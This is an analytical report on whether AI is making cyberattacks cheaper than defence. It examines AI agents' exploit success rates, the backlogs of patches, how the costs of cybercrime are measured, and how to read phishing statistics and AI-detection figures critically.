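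Irregular has also measured success rates, which affect the cost per success. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models tried to break into real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models cost the same per attempt, GPT-6 Astra's cost per success would range from less than a quarter to half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, depending on the difficulty. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so the results can't be used to estimate a cost per success for the best-protected targets.

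*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) gives a price from a real criminal campaign. The security company Gambit recovered a server from which somebody was running AI agents against online shops. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the attacker started 105 attack projects, and at least 27 companies suffered some kind of break-in. If each project cost $25, each success cost about $97. Gambit based part of its account on the agents' own logs, which may overstate their success. The attacker also took details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards, but still had to find a way to turn them into money.

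### How soon attacks follow publication

Google's researchers suspect that attackers find it easier to use AI on flaws developers have already published than to look for new ones. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups within seven days.

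Attackers now exploit some flaws sooner after publication. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, on the internet as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began to exploit five newly published flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their official numbers. Speed alone doesn't prove that the attackers used AI, since criminals exploited the Log4Shell flaw within hours of its publication in 2021.

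*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the investment firm a16z, describes an attack on a print-management program in which AI's role is clearer. One person directed a few hundred agents at two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents started from an empty workspace and made their first real break-in less than four hours later. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so the attacker didn't need a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

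### Writing the repair

AI can also write patches cheaply. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

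The contest's $152 per task is close to the $168 for breaking into AISI's network, but the two figures cover different work. Each contest task involved examining a program that could contain several flaws or none. The $152 excludes the cost of building the systems. It also excludes the time developers spend deciding whether to accept a patch, which may be the larger expense.

Anthropic's public ledger suggests that developers can't fix software flaws as fast as AI finds them. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. By early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 others as reported to maintainers, according to a VulnCheck review covered by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing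 Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix.

VulnCheck's review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. Outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but a confirmed finding isn't always worth a maintainer's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic service.

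But the ledger undercounts repairs because it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. It may also record fixes late. By 30 November Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger gained 412 patches in four weeks, after only 15 in the previous two months. It seems more likely that Anthropic had caught up on its records than that maintainers had written all 412 in those four weeks.

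Companies with paid staff can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than 1,000 in a month. So the backlog in Anthropic's ledger probably depends more on who maintains the software than on how hard the patches are to write.

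AI could also help developers avoid some flaws. In formal verification, a developer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and a computer checks the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating-system kernel, seL4. If AI makes proofs much less work to write, developers can rule out whole kinds of flaw before release, and users won't have to install patches for them later.

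The proofs cover only the properties somebody chose to prove. For one library, they show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the library does everything correctly. Users are also protected only once they switch to the verified version.

### More flaws, but perhaps not more attacks

The number of published software flaws has more than doubled since 2025. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck counted 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November, and another tracker counted 97,664 by the next day. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

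A steady share means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the number published. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws published in 2025 and 1,400 of those published so far in 2026. The 2026 figure may still grow, because attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

Counts of new and exploited software flaws are rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, recorded 57,883 new flaws and 674 additions to catalogues of exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, but it warns against dividing one by the other. More organisations can now assign official numbers to flaws, which raises the first count even if the software hasn't changed. The catalogues record when someone listed a flaw, rather than when attackers began to use it.

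Google's figures show a smaller rise. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If attackers kept up that pace, the total for the year would be about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025.

More exploited flaws don't necessarily mean more victims. Criminals with limited time might use a new flaw instead of an old one, and a single flaw can give them access to hundreds of organisations, as in the print-management attack. In September, Martin reported that attacks had not risen to match the record patching. On 3 November, he wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws.

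Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, mainly by letting them combine freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The September statement is therefore out of date. However, part of the rise could come from criminals who switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so the total number of attacks may have grown less.

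According to the NCSC, these attacks exploited only known weaknesses, and organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks by following established advice. The current tools are also easy to detect, though later ones may not be. Attackers seem to have gained mostly by exploiting known weaknesses with less work, while defenders have put much of their AI effort into finding new ones.

### Why installation may decide the balance

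A developer writes a patch once, but every organisation that uses the program has to install it. Suppose AI finds a flaw for $4 and writes the patch for $152, and 10,000 organisations each spend one hour testing and installing it at the US average wage of $34.55. Testing and installation would then cost $345,500, so even if finding the flaw and writing the patch became free, defenders' combined costs would fall by less than 0.1%.

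The cost of installing patches doesn't necessarily double when the number of flaws does, because one update can contain hundreds of patches. Browsers and phones often install updates automatically, at little cost to the user. Installation is expensive for hospital systems, factory controls and old business programs, where somebody has to test each update and arrange a time to restart the machines.

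Faster attacks make it more dangerous to install patches slowly. Suppose 10,000 systems have the same flaw, and 8,000 of them still lack the patch one day after its release, 4,000 after a week and 1,000 after a month.

| First attack | Systems still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| After a month | 1,000 |
| After a week | 4,000 |
| After one day | 8,000 |

If AI cuts the time to exploit from a month to a day, eight times as many systems are vulnerable when the attacks begin, even if owners update as quickly as before. To keep the number of vulnerable systems at 1,000, owners would have to update 90% of the systems within a day. If that doubled their spending on updates, the shift in the attackers' favour would increase by 0.69, not counting any savings in the attackers' own costs.

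Organisations could save money by installing the most urgent patches first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends judging urgency by whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and how much the business depends on it. If only 1.4% of flaws ever matter to attackers, a company that could identify them in advance would avoid most of the urgent work. But it may not get enough warning. Baines found none of the OpenEMR flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, even though attackers had been using some of them for weeks.

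The NCSC now advises organisations to install urgent patches within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online may be cheaper than patching it quickly, because an outside attacker must then find another way into the network to reach the flaw. A company can disconnect a system once, but it has to keep installing patches for as long as it runs the software. It first has to know which systems it has, though, and Equifax missed the vulnerable application.

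## What cybercrime costs its victims and society

In February 2011 a report for the UK government estimated that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. It said companies bore £21 billion of this, mostly through spying and stolen business secrets. Many experts didn't believe the report, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of researchers to find out what was known. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012) found no obvious basis for the company figures. They left industrial spying out of their own estimates because there was no reliable evidence, and they separated several kinds of cost that people often add together.

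### Four kinds of cost

| Quantity | What it covers | Example from phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | What criminals take in, before their expenses | Money taken from victims' accounts |
| Direct losses | Harm to the victims of a particular crime | The same money, plus time spent resetting passwords |
| Indirect losses | Harm to society because the crime exists, even when an attack fails | Customers avoid online banking, so banks need more branch staff |
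| Defence costs | Prevention, including its side effects | Spam filters, takedowns, police work, and genuine emails lost in the junk folder |

Anderson and colleagues calculate what cybercrime costs society by adding direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. They leave out criminal revenue because direct losses already include it. If a thief takes $1,000 and the victim and the bank spend $150 worth of time sorting it out, the direct loss is $1,150, and adding the thief's revenue would count the $1,000 twice.

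A total that combines defence spending and losses can also hide a change in the balance between attackers and defenders. If a bank spends an extra $1 million on controls and its fraud losses fall by $1 million, the total stays the same, although defence has become more expensive and theft less common.

Criminal revenue gives only a rough upper limit on the attacker's cost, since few criminals would keep running a business that loses money. A phisher who takes $1,000 may have spent $50 or $900 to get it.

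Anderson and colleagues report expenses for one illegal trade, online pharmacies that sold unlicensed drugs. These pharmacies paid 35 to 40% of their revenue to advertisers, many of them spammers. They spent about 20% on supplies and shipping, and 10 to 15% on card processing. The operators typically kept 10 to 20%. AI could make the advertising cheaper, but it would do little to lower the price of pills or postage. A similar breakdown for phishing would be very useful for estimating how much AI can save phishers.

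### When defence costs more than the crime

The 2012 study gives rough costs per citizen per year. Its researchers trusted the orders of magnitude but not much more.

| Type of crime | Cost of the crime itself | Defence and indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional fraud that has moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence and enforcement cost much less than the amount stolen |
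| Fraud that computers have transformed, such as payment card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Defence costs about as much as the losses, and indirect losses are several times higher |
| New computer crimes, such as phishing and fake antivirus software | A couple of dollars in total | At least ten times what criminals earn |

Spam is the most extreme example of defence costing more than criminals earn. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Even if all spammers together earned three times as much, defence would have cost over 100 times their earnings.

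The gap was smaller for online banking. Anderson and colleagues estimated that criminals took $320 million a year through phishing and $370 million through malicious software, while banks' technical defences cost about $1 billion. The phishing estimate is weak because the researchers multiplied 560,000 victims, the top of an estimated range, by a survey's average loss of $572, an average they call "extremely suspect".

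Defence can be worthwhile even when it costs more than the crime. Without spam filters, spammers would send more and earn more, and email might become almost unusable. Nobody has measured what the losses would be without the filters, so we don't know whether they were worth $1 billion. The ratio also describes a single point in time, so it can't show whether attack or defence has become cheaper since.

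### What had changed by 2019

Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), most of whom had worked on the original study, repeated it seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. They found much the same overall pattern, although phones had replaced PCs as the main consumer device and many services had moved to the cloud. Tax and welfare fraud still cost each citizen hundreds of dollars, payment fraud tens of dollars, and the new computer crimes tens of cents. They estimated that defending against the infrastructure behind payment fraud and the new crimes cost tens of dollars per citizen. Clayton (2019), one of the researchers, gives a defence cost of about $100 per person in his talk *Plus Ça Change*, so these estimates are rough.

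Individual crimes had changed a lot. Fake antivirus software had almost disappeared, while technical support scams were growing rapidly. Fraud through hijacked company telephone systems had fallen from $4.96 billion to $3.88 billion, after calls became cheaper. Ransomware, cryptocurrency scams and business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get money transferred, were new to the study. Sales of pirated software and unlicensed drugs had also fallen, according to *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper.

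Both studies recommend spending less in anticipation of cybercrime, for example on antivirus software and firewalls, and more on catching criminals. In 2012 the world spent an estimated $3.4 billion on antivirus software and only $400 million on policing cybercrime. The researchers argued that a small number of gangs were behind many incidents, so a few arrests could prevent a lot of crime.

The advice works only if police can reach the gangs. Anderson and colleagues blamed a lack of Russian cooperation for the survival of large spam operations, and Tycoon 2FA kept operating after its takedown in 2026. Arrests would also prevent less crime if AI let many small groups operate without large suppliers. But the advice still makes sense for phishing services that thousands of criminals share.

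Nobody seems to have repeated the full accounting since generative AI became widespread. More recent figures come from separate series, each covering only part of the cost.

### What the current figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses in these complaints totalled $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion and business email compromise for $3.05 billion. Phishing and spoofing had the most complaints, 191,561, but only $216 million in losses.

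That small sum may understate the harm from phishing, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a fake email leads to a fraudulent wire transfer, the loss may be counted under business email compromise. The reported ransomware losses of $32 million are far too low, because they normally leave out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims report no loss at all.

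Reported losses can also exceed what criminals earn. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted thefts, and the banks froze 58% of it. If a bank returns the money, the thief has paid for an attack that earned nothing, although the victim may have reported a large loss.

The FBI's AI label covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, but it means only that the complaint mentions AI. A victim may not notice that a model wrote the message, or may wrongly suspect that one did. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI.

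Other series count phishing sites instead of money. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) gives 3.8 million attacks in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million in 2024. It counts each distinct phishing site as one attack, even if criminals advertise the site through thousands of links. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 1,069,681 attacks from April to June 2026, 10% more than in the previous quarter but fewer than the 1,130,393 in the same months of 2025.

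Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted 1.96 million phishing attacks between May 2024 and April 2025, about half APWG's annual number. It reports a rise of 182% since 2021. Interisle, a consulting group, used its own rules to group nearly four million reports into attacks. Both organisations' counts depend on which sites people report and how the reports are grouped, so a rise within one series is more informative than a difference between the two. Neither count includes the number of victims or the cost of an attack.

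Because victim surveys sample the population, they can capture crimes that nobody reported. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 3.7 million incidents of fraud in the year to March 2020, according to the UK Statistics Authority. About two-thirds involved bank or credit accounts. The estimate counts incidents rather than losses, and it includes some fraud that happened offline.

National surveys are hard to compare because they ask different questions. Clayton cites an Australian survey that suggests losses of hundreds of dollars per person per year, and a project in six European countries that found losses of €10. Australians may lose more, but the gap is so wide that the surveys probably also counted different things as losses.

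### Four ways to misread a trend

Many victims never report their losses to the police or the FBI, so some organisations multiply reported losses to estimate the true amount. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) covers one such estimate, a Consumer Federation of America figure about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation's figures for cryptocurrency and AI-related losses are also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that it used the same multiplier throughout. Its total therefore rises by the same 26% as the FBI's and adds no information about the trend.

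A change in the share of victims who report can by itself make reported losses rise or fall. If Americans lost $100 billion in both 2024 and 2025 but reported 16.6% of it in the first year and 20.9% in the second, reported losses would rise by 26% with no increase in crime.

Surveys that ask about money have a different problem. A few people suffer most of the losses, and Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, found evidence that one or two answers often account for most of an estimate. Nobody checks these answers, and SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) explains that the errors don't cancel out, because a person can exaggerate a loss by $2 million but nobody can report a loss of minus $2 million.

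In an example from Florêncio and Herley, researchers survey 5,000 people to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, so each reported dollar adds $40,000 to the estimate. One false claim of $50,000 would add $2 billion.

Truthful answers can distort estimates of losses almost as much as false ones. Suppose that in a population of 200 million, one person in 100,000 loses $1 million, for a total of $2 billion. About 95% of surveys of 5,000 people would include none of these victims and miss the entire loss. A survey that included one would lead to an estimate of $40 billion. Annual surveys could therefore show enormous rises and falls even if actual losses stayed the same. Counts of incidents are much steadier, because one person can add only a few.

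Counting rules and reporting channels change too. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024, while extortion complaints rose from 48,223 to 86,415. Some of this shift could be due to people or analysts classifying the same kinds of message differently. The number of phishing email campaigns in APWG's data fell by 45% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, while mail systems were stopping users from forwarding suspicious emails to APWG. Stricter phishing filters can therefore make phishing appear to decline partly because they block reports of it.

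Cybercrime can grow simply because people do more online. The 2019 study found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. For example, if spending doubles while fraud falls from $3 to $2.80 per $1,000 spent, total fraud still rises by 87%. Loss totals should therefore be reported with the amount of activity that criminals could attack, such as the value of online payments.

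### How the same rise can have opposite causes

Even a perfectly accurate loss total couldn't show whether attacks had become cheaper. It is the product of three numbers:

losses = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The attacker's cost doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose criminals make a million attempts at ten cents each, one in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim $16,600. Victims lose $16.6 million in total, and the criminals spend $100 per success.

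In the first scenario, AI halves the cost of an attempt, and criminals make 26% more attempts. In the second, people have become so wary of AI fakes that attempts succeed half as often. Criminals make as many attempts as before but choose richer victims, who lose about two and a half times as much.

| | Before | Attacks get cheaper | Attacks get dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 1,260,000 | 1,000,000 |
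| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Successes | 1,000 | 1,260 | 500 |
| Loss per success | $16,600 | $16,600 | $41,832 |
| Total losses | $16.6 million | $20.9 million | $20.9 million |
| Cost per success | $100 | $50 | $200 |

Losses rise by 26% in both scenarios, as they did in the FBI's figures for 2025, but the cost per successful attack halves in the first and doubles in the second. If the cost of defence stayed the same, the shift would be 0.69 in the first, in the attackers' favour, and −0.69 in the second. Criminals still make money in the second scenario because each victim is worth more to them.

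The FBI's data allow part of this breakdown because they include both complaints and losses. SecurityWeek reports a total of 860,000 complaints for 2024. The changes from 2024 to 2025 vary a lot by type of crime.

| Category | Complaints | Loss per complaint | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | +17% | +7% | +26% |
| Investment fraud | +52% | −14% | +32% |
| Business email compromise | +16% | −5% | +10% |
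| Phishing and spoofing | −1% | +211% | +208% |

Investment fraud accounts for about half of the increase in total losses. In phishing, the number of complaints hardly changed, but the average loss rose from $362 to $1,127. Criminals may have become better at cashing out or chosen richer victims, or a few very large cases may have raised the average. The number of complaints doesn't equal the number of successful attacks, because many people report messages that didn't fool them. The data also don't include the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated.

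Counts of attempts exist for some crimes, but they are hard to match with losses. Fortra, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, saw 88% more attempts at fraudulent wire transfers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. The average amount requested rose by 45%, to $61,732. But one gang, which Fortra calls Scripted Sparrow, caused much of the increase in attempts, and the amounts requested become losses only if somebody pays. Even with complete figures for attempts and successes, researchers would need to know what the gang spent on its emails, staff and money mules.

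### What can feed an estimate of defence cost

The 2012 study is more useful for the defender's side because it itemizes spending. These are its worldwide estimates, mostly for 2010 to 2012.

| Item | Annual cost | Where it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| Technical security for online banking | $1 billion | Defence against phishing, including takedowns and login codes |
| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion | Protection of computers generally |
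| Development of patches | $1 billion | Defence against software flaws |
| General security at companies | $10 billion | Security staff and tools |
| Police work | $400 million | Investigation of all cybercrimes |
| Users' clean-up of infected computers | $10 billion | Response after an attack |

The amounts are too old to use as current costs, but the list shows which items an estimate should cover. Each item's share of the total also determines how much a saving from AI on that item would reduce the total. Antivirus software, patch development, general company security and police work come to $14.8 billion. If AI halved the cost of developing patches, this total would fall by about 3%.

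The result depends heavily on the $10 billion estimate for general company security, which the researchers trusted only to an order of magnitude. The saving would be 5% if the true figure was $5 billion and 2% if it was $20 billion. Anderson and colleagues refused to publish totals because a sum of rough guesses and better measurements looks more precise than it is. Some items may also overlap, since companies buy antivirus software too.

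The patching figure leaves out the cost of installing patches. Anderson and colleagues cite Google, where each restart of employees' computers after an update to the core of the operating system cost more than $1 million in lost work. A modern estimate would need to include installation costs.

Anderson and colleagues classify the cost of cleaning up after an attack as an indirect loss, but because clean-up is a response, it could equally count as a defence cost. An estimate can put it in either category but not both, and must use the same category before and after AI.

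All these items measure what defenders spend, but the shift in the cost balance depends on what they would have to spend to hold losses at a fixed level. The two amounts differ if defenders spend money on the wrong things, as both studies suggest they do, so an estimate of the shift must be checked against loss figures. A smaller security budget is evidence of cheaper defence only if fraud losses per payment haven't risen and criminals are trying as hard as before.

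## How to tell an effect of AI from anecdote and other causes

If attacks become cheaper after criminals get AI, AI may not be the reason. To find its effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened over the same period without generative AI, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so a study needs a stand-in, such as an earlier period, a similar crime or a group of people without AI. Much of the best-known evidence doesn't include such a comparison.

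### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single incident | Somebody used AI in a real attack | How common this is, and whether the attack would have worked without AI |
| A laboratory demonstration | AI can do a task under test conditions | Whether criminals do it, and whether it saves them money |
| A survey of security chiefs | What they believe or worry about | Whether they are right |
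| A count of AI-written messages | How widely attackers use AI | What they save and how many people they harm |
| A trend | Something has changed | Why it changed |
| A comparison with a control group | How much AI changed the result, if the groups are otherwise alike | Whether the result holds for other people and newer models |

One well-documented incident can disprove a claim about what AI can't do, such as run most of an intrusion. Laboratory demonstrations are a poorer guide to what criminals do than they seem. Hughes and colleagues compare them to Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Researchers can carry it out, but criminals rarely use it because they have easier methods.

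Surveys mostly measure concern. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) cites one in which 79% of security leaders worried about the risks of generative AI, but those risks can include employees pasting company secrets into a chatbot. Darktrace's *How AI is changing the phishing landscape* reports that 73% of organisations say AI-powered threats are having an impact. However, a security chief who sees a good phishing email usually can't tell whether the criminal used AI to write it.

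Counts of AI-assisted attacks depend on what analysts notice. According to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*, the security company CrowdStrike found 89% more attacks involving AI in 2025. Attackers may have used AI more often, or analysts may have become better at spotting it.

### Where the 82.6% comes from

Many articles say that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use, a figure from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025). KnowBe4 sells email security and staff training, and the figure covers emails its own product analysed between September 2024 and February 2025. The company doesn't explain how it detected AI use, how it tested the method or how often the method is wrong.

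The claim became broader as it spread. Security Magazine's headline, *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI*, applied it to all phishing, though the article mentions that KnowBe4 analysed a sample. Chen and colleagues then cited it as background in their academic review, next to a claim that up to 54% of people click on AI phishing, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. KnowBe4's *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026) attributes the same comparison to "industry data". The two percentages match those in Heiding and colleagues' experiment with 101 volunteers, in which emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate. If they come from that experiment, they show that good emails get more clicks than ordinary scam emails, whether AI or a human expert writes them.

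KnowBe4 has also revised its figures between editions. In 2025 it put the share for 2024 at 73.8%, but its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) gives 79.9% for the same year and 85.8% for the latest six months. The unexplained revision of 6.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 5.9-point increase since 2024.

The 2026 article shows what KnowBe4's analysts look for. One extortion email began with a chatbot's introduction to its answer, which the criminal had forgotten to delete. This is close to proof that AI was used. Emojis and needless formatting code are weaker signs, since people and ordinary design software produce them too. The article gives no error rate and doesn't say whether the 82.6% figure was based on these signs. Darktrace counts long messages among its "signs of AI usage", although people wrote long emails before 2022.

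Software that tries to recognise AI text has particular trouble with short emails. In October 2023 the security company Egress reported that such software often needs at least 250 characters. It found that 44.9% of phishing emails were shorter than that and another 26.5% were under 500 characters, so the software was unreliable or useless on 71.4% of them (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Phishing Emails Almost Impossible to Detect, Report Finds*). Jack Chapman, who according to Verdict led threat intelligence at Egress at the time, later introduced the KnowBe4 report with the 82.6% figure. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, since the emails in KnowBe4's sample averaged 1,058 characters and detectors may have improved. But readers can't tell how KnowBe4 solved the problem of short emails.

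### How false positives change the share

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss AI-written emails, and it can flag human ones, which is a false positive. The share it reports is:

reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 phishing emails. A detector recognises 90% of those, or 180, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 800, or 160. It reports that AI wrote 34% of the emails, when the true share is 20%. Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true share by rearranging the formula:

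true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. The next table applies it to a high and a low reported share, for a detector that recognises 95% of AI-written emails.

| False-positive rate | True share if the reported share is 82.6% | True share if the reported share is 14% |
|---|---|---|
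| 1% | 87% | 14% |
| 5% | 86% | 10% |
| 10% | 85% | 5% |
| 50% | 72% | Impossible |
| 70% | 50% | Impossible |

A moderate number of false positives would not change KnowBe4's figure much. If the false-positive rate is low, the true share is even higher than the reported one, because the detector also misses some AI emails. The true share would drop to half only if the method flagged 70% of human-written emails. That rate would be very poor for a proper detector, but a loose list of "signs of AI" could produce it. False positives distort low shares much more, since a false-positive rate of 10% would turn a true share of 5% into a reported 14%.

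Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, measured false positives by running three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda had caught since February 2022. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they assumed people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a detector that flagged any of those was probably wrong. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with AI.

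Hao and colleagues used their most precise detector to estimate that AI wrote at least 51% of spam in April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise messages. These estimates allow for false positives. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, wrongly applied the 51% figure to all malicious emails.

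The main weakness of this method is that human writing can change. If people now write more like chatbots, a detector that rarely flagged human emails in 2022 may flag them more often today. Text from newer models could also be harder to recognise, which would make the estimate too low.

### Why use of AI doesn't prove cheaper attacks or more harm

The share of phishing emails written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI lowers attackers' costs. Suppose a phisher sends a million emails a month with text copied from a free kit, then has a chatbot rewrite the text and keeps sending the same number. The AI-written share of his emails rises from zero to 100%, but his costs hardly change, and he may not deceive any more people. Another criminal might use AI to research his targets and then write the emails himself. His costs fall a lot, but a detector of AI-written text finds nothing in his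 emails.

According to Columbia Engineering, Hao said that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategies. Cleaner emails might deceive more people, but counting emails doesn't measure whether they do. AI was also much rarer in business email compromise, where a single success can bring in tens of thousands of dollars, than in ordinary spam. Hughes and colleagues likewise say of their forum evidence that criminals can find AI useful without it meaningfully changing crime.

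KnowBe4's 2026 report estimates that AI-driven attacks are seven times more efficient than those that rely on manual research. But it doesn't give the hours, prices or success rates behind the estimate, so readers can't convert it into a cost per successful attack.

### What else has changed since 2022

Several other things could have made phishing cheaper or more common over the same years.

| Other cause | How it could look like an effect of AI | A comparison that would help |
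|---|---|---|
| Phishing-as-a-service | Beginners run better attacks because they rent them | Services with and without AI features |
| Cryptocurrency | Higher prices attract fraudsters and investors, and coins make cash-out easier | Similar frauds paid for by bank transfer |
| Cheap domains | Criminals put up more sites | Attacks that don't need a new domain |
| Policing | Attacks rise when police shift their attention elsewhere | Places or services that the police treated differently |
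| Reporting changes | The count rises because more people report | A fixed group of mailboxes, checked in the same way each year |

A simple trend mixes the effect of AI with other causes. For example, *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper about using AI to waste scammers' time, cites the security company SlashNext's finding that malicious phishing emails rose by 1,265%, which news coverage linked to ChatGPT. The rise came after ChatGPT's release, but so did many other changes, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

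The starting date also affects the apparent trend. APWG counted 425,808 phishing sites in June 2026, the highest monthly total in more than three years. But it counted 597,789 in April 2023, so someone who started from that month could report that phishing fell by 29% as AI spread.

### The before-and-after study of ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel tested statistically whether cybercrime rose when ChatGPT appeared. Hughes and colleagues cite the study in their review of earlier research. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it:

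reports in a week = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after release + β₃ × weeks since release + error

"After release" is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before ChatGPT's release, β₂ is the jump at release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The counterfactual is the earlier trend continued past the release.

The first dataset came from AbuseIPDB, where website owners and security teams report the internet addresses of computers that attack them. It covers 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. Luu and Samuel found that the weekly number of reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million, about 24% above the old trend. The second dataset, from Chainabuse, contains 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from January 2021 to October 2023. Weekly reports jumped by about 722, or 76%, and then grew faster than before.

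Both jumps are statistically significant and remain so in a second model that accounts for the similarity of neighbouring weeks. For the scam reports, the second model also controls for the price of Bitcoin. In that model, the jump is about 700 reports a week, with a wide margin of error from 58 to 1,342, and the faster growth afterwards is no longer significant.

The jump in AbuseIPDB's data also seems to have faded. After the release, the gap between the two lines shrank by 16,670 reports each week. Luu and Samuel call this trivial compared with the jump of 1.12 million, but over the roughly 47 weeks that followed, it adds up to almost 800,000, or about 70% of the jump. This estimate is uncertain because the change in trend wasn't statistically significant, but a lasting rise isn't well established either.

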